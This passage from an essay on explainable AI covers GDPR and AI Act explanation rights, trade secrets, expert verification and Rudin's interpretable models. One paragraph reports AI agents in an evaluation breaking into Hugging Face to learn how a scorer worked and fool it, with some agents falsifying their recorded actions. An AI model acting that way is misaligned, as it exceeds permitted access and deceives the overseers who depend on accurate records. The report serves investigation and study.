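The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match the real procedure, but they don't give the recipient a way to detect one. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that the agency also give CK a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the information. The Court did not include such a list in what Article 15 requires.

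### Which letter would the bank have to send?

An attribution chart alone would probably not be enough. It would show the applicant that savings counted for more than income, but not that the bank requires a score of 225,000 or which customer it used for comparison. Like "equal weighting", the chart describes how important the data were without explaining how they produced the result.

If the bank used a neural network, printing its weights would clearly not meet the Court's requirements. Printing the actual rule, income plus five times savings, might be acceptable because it is short and the Court objected to complex formulas. A letter that met the requirements could read: "We used your income and your savings. We add your income to five times your savings and lend if the total reaches 225,000. Yours was 200,000. You would have qualified with savings of 30,000 and the same income, or with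 an income of 100,000 and the same savings."

This letter combines a description of an interpretable model with two counterfactual explanations. It would advise her poorly about income, since a raise of 10,000 would be enough if her savings grew as expected. But the judgment doesn't require the bank to predict how one part of her life would affect another. A sentence about what happens if she earns more and continues to save would help her, though it would go beyond what the Court asked for.

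The bank couldn't list them all for a black-box model with more than 100 counterfactuals, and the Court gave no rule for choosing among them. The bank could follow the Court's suggestion by giving the counterfactual that suits it best, so this part of Bordt and colleagues' objection still stands. A regulator could require the bank to state, for each item of data, whether changing that item alone would have reversed the decision. For 20 features, this would be a short table. But it would miss decisions that only a combination of changes can reverse, and Bordt and colleagues found a model trained on breast cancer data for which no single change worked.

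### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. It can still apply when a bank's loan officers make the final decision, because the Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further and covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output. Anyone who is significantly affected by such a decision and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The loan officer would therefore have to add to the letter whether she only confirmed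 the score or also weighed other information.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. An amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, with two exceptions for specific kinds of data processing. The applicant can therefore still rely on Article 15 if the decision was fully automated.

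Article 86's effective date is less clear than it should be. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, will apply to systems such as credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. Provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone also apply from August 2026 according to a law firm's briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

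Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. A bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. Until a court or the European Commission settles this, an applicant whose refusal was fully automated has a stronger case under the GDPR.

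The Omnibus could also make it easier to test for discrimination. Comparing how a model treats different ethnic groups requires knowing each applicant's ethnicity, and European law tightly restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a allows a bank that uses a high-risk system to process this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't require the bank to test for bias.

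### Can the bank refuse because its model is secret?

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit formula can meet this definition. Publishing it could help competitors and let applicants arrange their figures to pass. Austrian law therefore generally denied people access when it would endanger a business or trade secret.

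The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy has to give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data. Protecting a secret can limit what she receives, but the GDPR says it should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

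The conflict is often smaller than companies suggest, because the Court doesn't want complex formulas in letters to customers. Without revealing its whole model, a bank can tell an applicant which data it used and what would have changed the result. The conflict is real in the loan example, where the formula is simple and the letter discloses all of it. Even if the letter left the formula out, an applicant who knew that the score was a weighted sum could work out from the two counterfactuals and her own figures that a dollar of savings counts five times as much as a dollar of income.

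The ruling also gives someone other than the bank a chance to see how the bank really makes its decisions. An authority that received both the bank's formula and its letter could run the applicant's figures through the formula and check whether the letter was true. But the Court introduced this process to decide what one person may see, so an authority might receive only what it needs for that decision. Although one applicant's file can show that a letter misstated the formula, the authority would need to examine decisions about many applicants to find out whether the bank treats women worse than men.

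## Should explanation give way to verification or to interpretable models?

An authority that had both the bank's formula and its letter could check whether the letter was true. Afroogh and colleagues would instead have experts check whether the model's outputs are reliable. If qualified people have tested and certified a credit model, customers can rely on it as patients rely on a prescription, and nobody has to write an explanation that may be false.

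*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* has 49 authors, and they don't all hold the same view. One of them, Karimi, thinks that XAI is really a search for causal models.

### Certifying outputs

The most important of the programme's four parts is "interactive AI", in which domain experts and developers interact with a system to check its outputs. The name is confusing because it doesn't refer to dialogues in which a recipient questions an explanation. The experts help to choose the training data, give feedback during development, run standard tests and sit on review panels. They then certify how well the system performed under controlled conditions, and audits track its accuracy in use. The refused applicant has no direct role in this process. She trusts a professional, who relies on outputs that experts have verified.

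The other three parts are smaller:

- AI epistemology would work out when a model's output counts as scientific knowledge, and set standards for replicating and refuting it.
- User-sensible AI would fit systems to particular communities, usually through a professional. A specialist in child development, for example, would turn verified outputs into guidance suited to a child's age.
- Model-centred interpretability would keep LIME, SHAP and the study of circuits as tools for developers, provided that nobody presents the results as facts about the world.

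This programme mostly relocates explanation rather than abolishing it. Afroogh and colleagues still want communication tailored to each user's age and expertise, but from a human professional. But a loan officer who knows only that experts certified the model can tell the applicant very little.

Afroogh and colleagues admit that expert panels could bring the biases of their discipline, slow deployment and fall under the control of powerful interests. Verifying lending decisions is also difficult because a bank can see whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Himabindu Lakkaraju and her co-authors named this the selective labels problem in 2017. The bank could get around the problem by lending to a random sample of the people its model would refuse. That would cost money, but without those loans the experts would be comparing the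 model's guesses about refused applicants with their own.

### Must an explanation be either faithful or simple?

Reformers would keep explanations and have experts check them. Afroogh and colleagues reply that an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation only creates "expert-endorsed misinformation". That reply assumes the explanations are unfaithful, and they offer two arguments to show that this can't be fixed. They call one of them the deep-superficial paradox. It runs as follows:

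1. A faithful explanation of a complex model has to reproduce the model's complexity.
2. Most people can't follow an explanation that complex.
3. An explanation they can follow leaves out or distorts much of what the model does.
4. So no explanation is both accurate and understandable.

Step 3 is flawed because an explanation can omit details without distorting the rest. Suppose a bank used a network with a million weights and told an applicant, "With savings of 30,000 and everything else the same, the network would have approved you." The bank can confirm this by running the network once more. The sentence omits almost everything about the network, but it is easy to understand and exactly true.

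Omissions can still make an explanation useless. Afroogh and colleagues describe an example from Rudin in which the heatmaps for the labels "husky" and "flute" were almost identical for the same photograph of a dog. Even if both heatmaps were faithful, they wouldn't show why the classifier preferred one label. In another example, a heatmap highlights a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found, which doesn't help her decide whether to do a biopsy. An explanation therefore has to be complete enough to answer the question someone is asking. Many heatmaps are too incomplete to do that, but the paradox holds only if every explanation is.

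Computer scientists have found better support for the pessimists. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs by Bassan and others and by Adolfi and others that finding faithful and interpretable explanations is typically NP-hard or worse. Roughly, this means that no known method is guaranteed to find them in a reasonable time for a large model. These results concern the worst case, and they apply to finding explanations, whereas checking a proposed counterfactual takes only a single run of the model. The bank may therefore be able to promise that its explanation is true, but not that it is the simplest one.

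In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) suggest serving two audiences at once by dividing an explanation into a hypothesis about what a part of the model does and the evidence for it. They use the analogy of the claim that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate. A patient can understand this claim without reading the clinical trials, while a pharmacologist can check them.

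The bank could do the same with the claim "Your address made no difference". The evidence would be an engineer's record of running the application with every address in the bank's area. By this standard, a chart of SHAP values might be evidence for an explanation but is not one itself, because somebody still has to state the claim. The applicant would also have to trust whoever checked the evidence, just as she would have to trust the experts who certified the model.

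### Does a model of a model need a further model?

The other argument is about surrogates. Afroogh and colleagues call the black box *M*₁ and its surrogate *M*₂, and ask whether *M*₂ matches *M*₁ completely and faithfully. If it does, *M*₁ is interpretable after all and the surrogate is superfluous. If it doesn't, the relation between the two is opaque, so someone needs a third model to explain it. The third model either matches completely, which again makes the surrogates superfluous, or needs a fourth, and so on without end. In symbols, with *P* as the set of surrogates that don't match,

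$$(M_2\in P\;\rightarrow\;\text{superfluous or endless})\;\wedge\;(M_2\notin P\;\rightarrow\;\text{superfluous})$$

The regress begins only if every incomplete model needs another model to explain it, but people use incomplete models without one. The map of the London Underground leaves out the streets and distorts the distances. A passenger can use it without a second map to explain it, as long as she knows that she can trust it for the order of the stations but not for the length of a walk between them.

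Engineers can give the same kind of information about a surrogate. Suppose a straight line imitates the bank's network for savings between 20,000 and 30,000, and on a thousand new applications in that range its score is never more than 2,000 points from the network's. Users can judge from this comparison how far to trust the line, though it doesn't guarantee that the next score will be as close. Engineers can make the comparison without building a third model.

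Afroogh and colleagues could answer that agreement between outputs isn't enough, because they define faithfulness as a match between internal processes. LIME fails by that definition, but it was never presented as reproducing the internal process. Their more practical objection is that surrogates tend to be less accurate near a decision boundary, where people most want an explanation. An average error can hide this, so developers should report the error near the boundary separately.

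The other half of the dilemma isn't a contradiction either. If engineers found a short formula that matched the network everywhere, they could replace the network with it, and the surrogate would have served its purpose. Afroogh and colleagues compare their argument to Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that don't contain themselves contains itself if and only if it doesn't. That is impossible, but a surrogate can become unnecessary or stay imperfect. The argument also doesn't apply to counterfactuals that a program finds by running the model itself, since these involve no second model.

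Oh defends approximate explanations on the grounds that scientists routinely learn from simplified models. He draws on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that understanding depends less on seeing inside a model than on having evidence that connects it to the real world. On this view, researchers may use a post-hoc explanation to suggest a hypothesis, as long as they say the explanation is approximate and then test the hypothesis. Oh limits his defence to scientific models that researchers can access freely, so it doesn't cover an explanation in a bank's letter, which no one tests in this way.

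In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that scientists can't conclude from a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it that the world works the way the model does. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets fairly well with the Earth at the centre, but a perfect explanation of his calculations would not have revealed that the planets go round the Sun.

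### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The best argument for verification comes from medicine and doesn't depend on either paradox. Doctors have used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades, although scientists don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Afroogh and colleagues say clinical testing was enough to justify this, and they want the same approach to AI. The philosopher Alex John London had made a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), with aspirin and lithium among his examples. He argued that when causal knowledge is incomplete, showing that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works. He also wanted regulators to restrict each system to the tasks it had been tested for.

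Medicine gives good reason to distrust a plausible explanation that hasn't been tested against outcomes. Doctors once gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. It took a large trial, in 1989, to show that patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

But acetaminophen also shows why mechanisms matter. An overdose can destroy the liver. In the 1970s, researchers worked out that the body turns some of the drug into a toxic by-product and normally neutralises it with a substance called glutathione, which runs out after an overdose. This led to an antidote, acetylcysteine, which helps the body replace the glutathione. Doctors could prescribe normal doses without knowing how the drug relieved pain, but knowing how it damaged the liver gave them a way to treat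 overdoses.

Models also differ from tablets in that a tablet's contents stay the same from year to year, while a model's accuracy depends on conditions that may change. Afroogh and colleagues mention a model for predicting sepsis that turned out to detect patterns in the hospital's workflow instead of signs of the disease. They use the case to show that explanations led physicians to rely on the model too much. The case is also a problem for verification, because a test on the same hospital's records could have given the model a good score. The workflow might be different in another hospital, or in the same hospital a year later.

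Using a model can change the conditions that made its predictions accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known case. A system trained on records of pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because doctors had treated such patients as urgent cases and often sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send asthma patients home, it would have removed the care that kept them alive. Checking the predictions against the records would have confirmed the pattern. The researchers noticed the danger because one of their models consisted of rules they could read.

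A defender of verification can reply that the hospital should have tested decisions instead of predictions, by running a trial in which the model helped decide who went home. Such a trial would probably have exposed the problem, but patients might have died, and reading the rule was safer and cheaper. London's restriction to tested tasks would also help, provided regulators treat predicting deaths and deciding whom to admit as separate tasks.

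### Contesting a decision and investigating an incident

Certification shows how often a system is right. Suppose experts have certified that the bank's model is right 95% of the time. The refused applicant still can't tell whether her refusal is among the 5% of decisions that are wrong. Perhaps a clerk typed 25,000 into the savings field when she had 52,000. She can discover the error only if she learns what figure the bank used, and she can argue that the decision should change only if she knows that the figure affected it.

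The philosopher Maya Krishnan would say that this still doesn't require anyone to interpret the model. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want it as a means to other goals, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. She thinks they should pursue those goals directly instead of mistaking one possible means for the goal itself. For example, a regulator can check whether a bank discriminates by comparing its decisions across groups.

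Her argument works well for regulators, and Bordt and colleagues gave examiners much the same advice. It works less well for the applicant. A good track record may justify the bank's policy of using the model, but the applicant's complaint is about one decision. The bank could show the applicant the data it held and ask an officer to decide the case afresh, which would settle many disputes without anyone having to interpret the model. But if the model will decide the next application, this wouldn't tell the applicant how to qualify.

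Investigators also need to know why a system did something. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the scorer. The motive matters for prevention, because protecting only the answers better would have left these agents with the same reason to attack.

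The investigators relied on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which may not have been faithful. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. Because there was so much material, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyse it. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident they would have detected them. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

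Afroogh and colleagues propose tamper-resistant audit trails for multi-agent systems, which would have helped here. But even with a perfect record of what the agents did, the investigators would still have had to work out why the agents did it.

### Rudin's alternative

Rudin wants developers to use models people can read for important decisions, rather than ask people to rely on a certified black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that a surrogate that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. An interpretable model needs no surrogate because people can read the model itself.

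Her best-known example is a set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if any of these descriptions fits:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts that may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Readable rules aren't necessarily fair. Many people would object to treating young men differently because of their sex, but they can see that these rules do so and can argue about it.

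Holzinger objected that Rudin's advice would mean giving up the best-performing methods. For tables of meaningful features, such as income and savings, the evidence mostly favours Rudin. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain black-box models of who would repay a home-equity loan. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model and found that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they tried. She expects such results more generally because, when many different models fit the data almost equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. This gives a bank a reason to look for a simple model, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

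Rudin's case is weaker for language models. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, favors interpretable models where they are feasible. But it says that language models and many other modern systems have no known interpretable version, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. A bank can use an interpretable model to score applications, but a company that wants to know why its chatbot gave bad advice has no such model to turn to.

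It is also hard to say which models are interpretable. Nobody can grasp a regression with thousands of interacting terms, although people often assume that every regression is interpretable. Merry and colleagues propose a test that a model passes if someone can give a verified explanation of every part and of how the parts combine. A small, sparse neural network might pass while a large regression fails. They give a complete explanation of PREDICT, a model of heart-disease risk that doctors use in New Zealand. They also note that a model can pass the test and still be wrong about the world.

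Being able to read a model doesn't always help people catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw how the model worked, and others saw only its prediction. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output, but people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. Afroogh and colleagues cite this study against explanations, but the models it tested were simple formulas of the kind Rudin recommends, not black boxes with post-hoc explanations, so the result is at least as much a problem for her.

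### Evidence for and against

Miller, whose review of the social sciences influenced much of the work on contextual explanation, objects to systems that make a recommendation and then justify it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", which would let the user consider several options and show her the evidence for and against each, without necessarily recommending any.

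Thao Le, Miller and two co-authors built such a system in 2024 using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, it is

$$\text{weight}(h:e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not }h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose that 20% of the bank's borrowers who repaid had savings below 30,000, compared with 40% of those who didn't repay. The applicant's low savings then have a weight of log(0.2/0.4), or about −0.69, for the hypothesis that she will repay. If nine in ten borrowers repay, her savings lower the odds of repayment from 9:1 to 4.5:1, or from a 90% chance to about 82%. The loan officer can see that low savings count against the applicant but that she is still likely to repay.

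In the experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this system than with a recommendation, and relied on it less when it was wrong, though they were slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right. The results are encouraging, particularly since most explanations do little to reduce overreliance, but the experiments need repeating with professionals and real cases.

Afroogh and colleagues list evaluative AI among the approaches that their programme could include, but it doesn't fit easily with giving up explanation. If the evidence comes from a model, the officer needs to know that it reflects what the model computes, and if it comes from the bank's records, she needs to know that they still describe its customers. A figure for how much low savings count against someone can mislead as much as any other attribution.

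### Foundations before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues agree with much of the criticism but don't want to abandon the field. They think researchers have produced methods faster than they have decided what the methods are for. As evidence, they analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024.

| What the paper contained | Share of 617 papers |
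|---|---|
| A new method | 77% |
| A claim to have evaluated faithfulness | 56% |
| A new way to measure explanations | 17% |
| A formal definition of what the explanation should achieve | 11% |
| A study with users | 11% |

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, coded each paper by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about it. When Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. Because they checked so few, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%, so the smaller percentages in the table are rough. The difference between 77% and 11% is too large for this to matter much. The sample of papers also leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

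Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said the methods had helped significantly and 11 said moderately, together just over three quarters. These answers don't fit well with the view that the methods have failed, but people who liked them may have been more willing to answer. The paper also points to earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. In its own survey, 15 people said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. More people chose a method because it was easy to use than because rigorous research supported it.

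Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that XAI cannot count on its foundations coming later, as they did in deep learning. Deep learning engineers found methods that worked long before anyone had a good theory of them, but they had a clear measure of progress in the accuracy of their predictions, which kept improving. XAI has no such measure, so researchers can go on inventing methods without finding out whether any of them is an improvement.

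They propose that every paper should define its goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, name a real use and evaluate the method with people in that setting. Their favourite example of a clear goal is the counterfactual explanation, because it specifies exactly what to look for. A researcher who wanted to improve the bank's letters would have to say whether a letter should help applicants qualify or contest a mistake, and then count how many succeeded.
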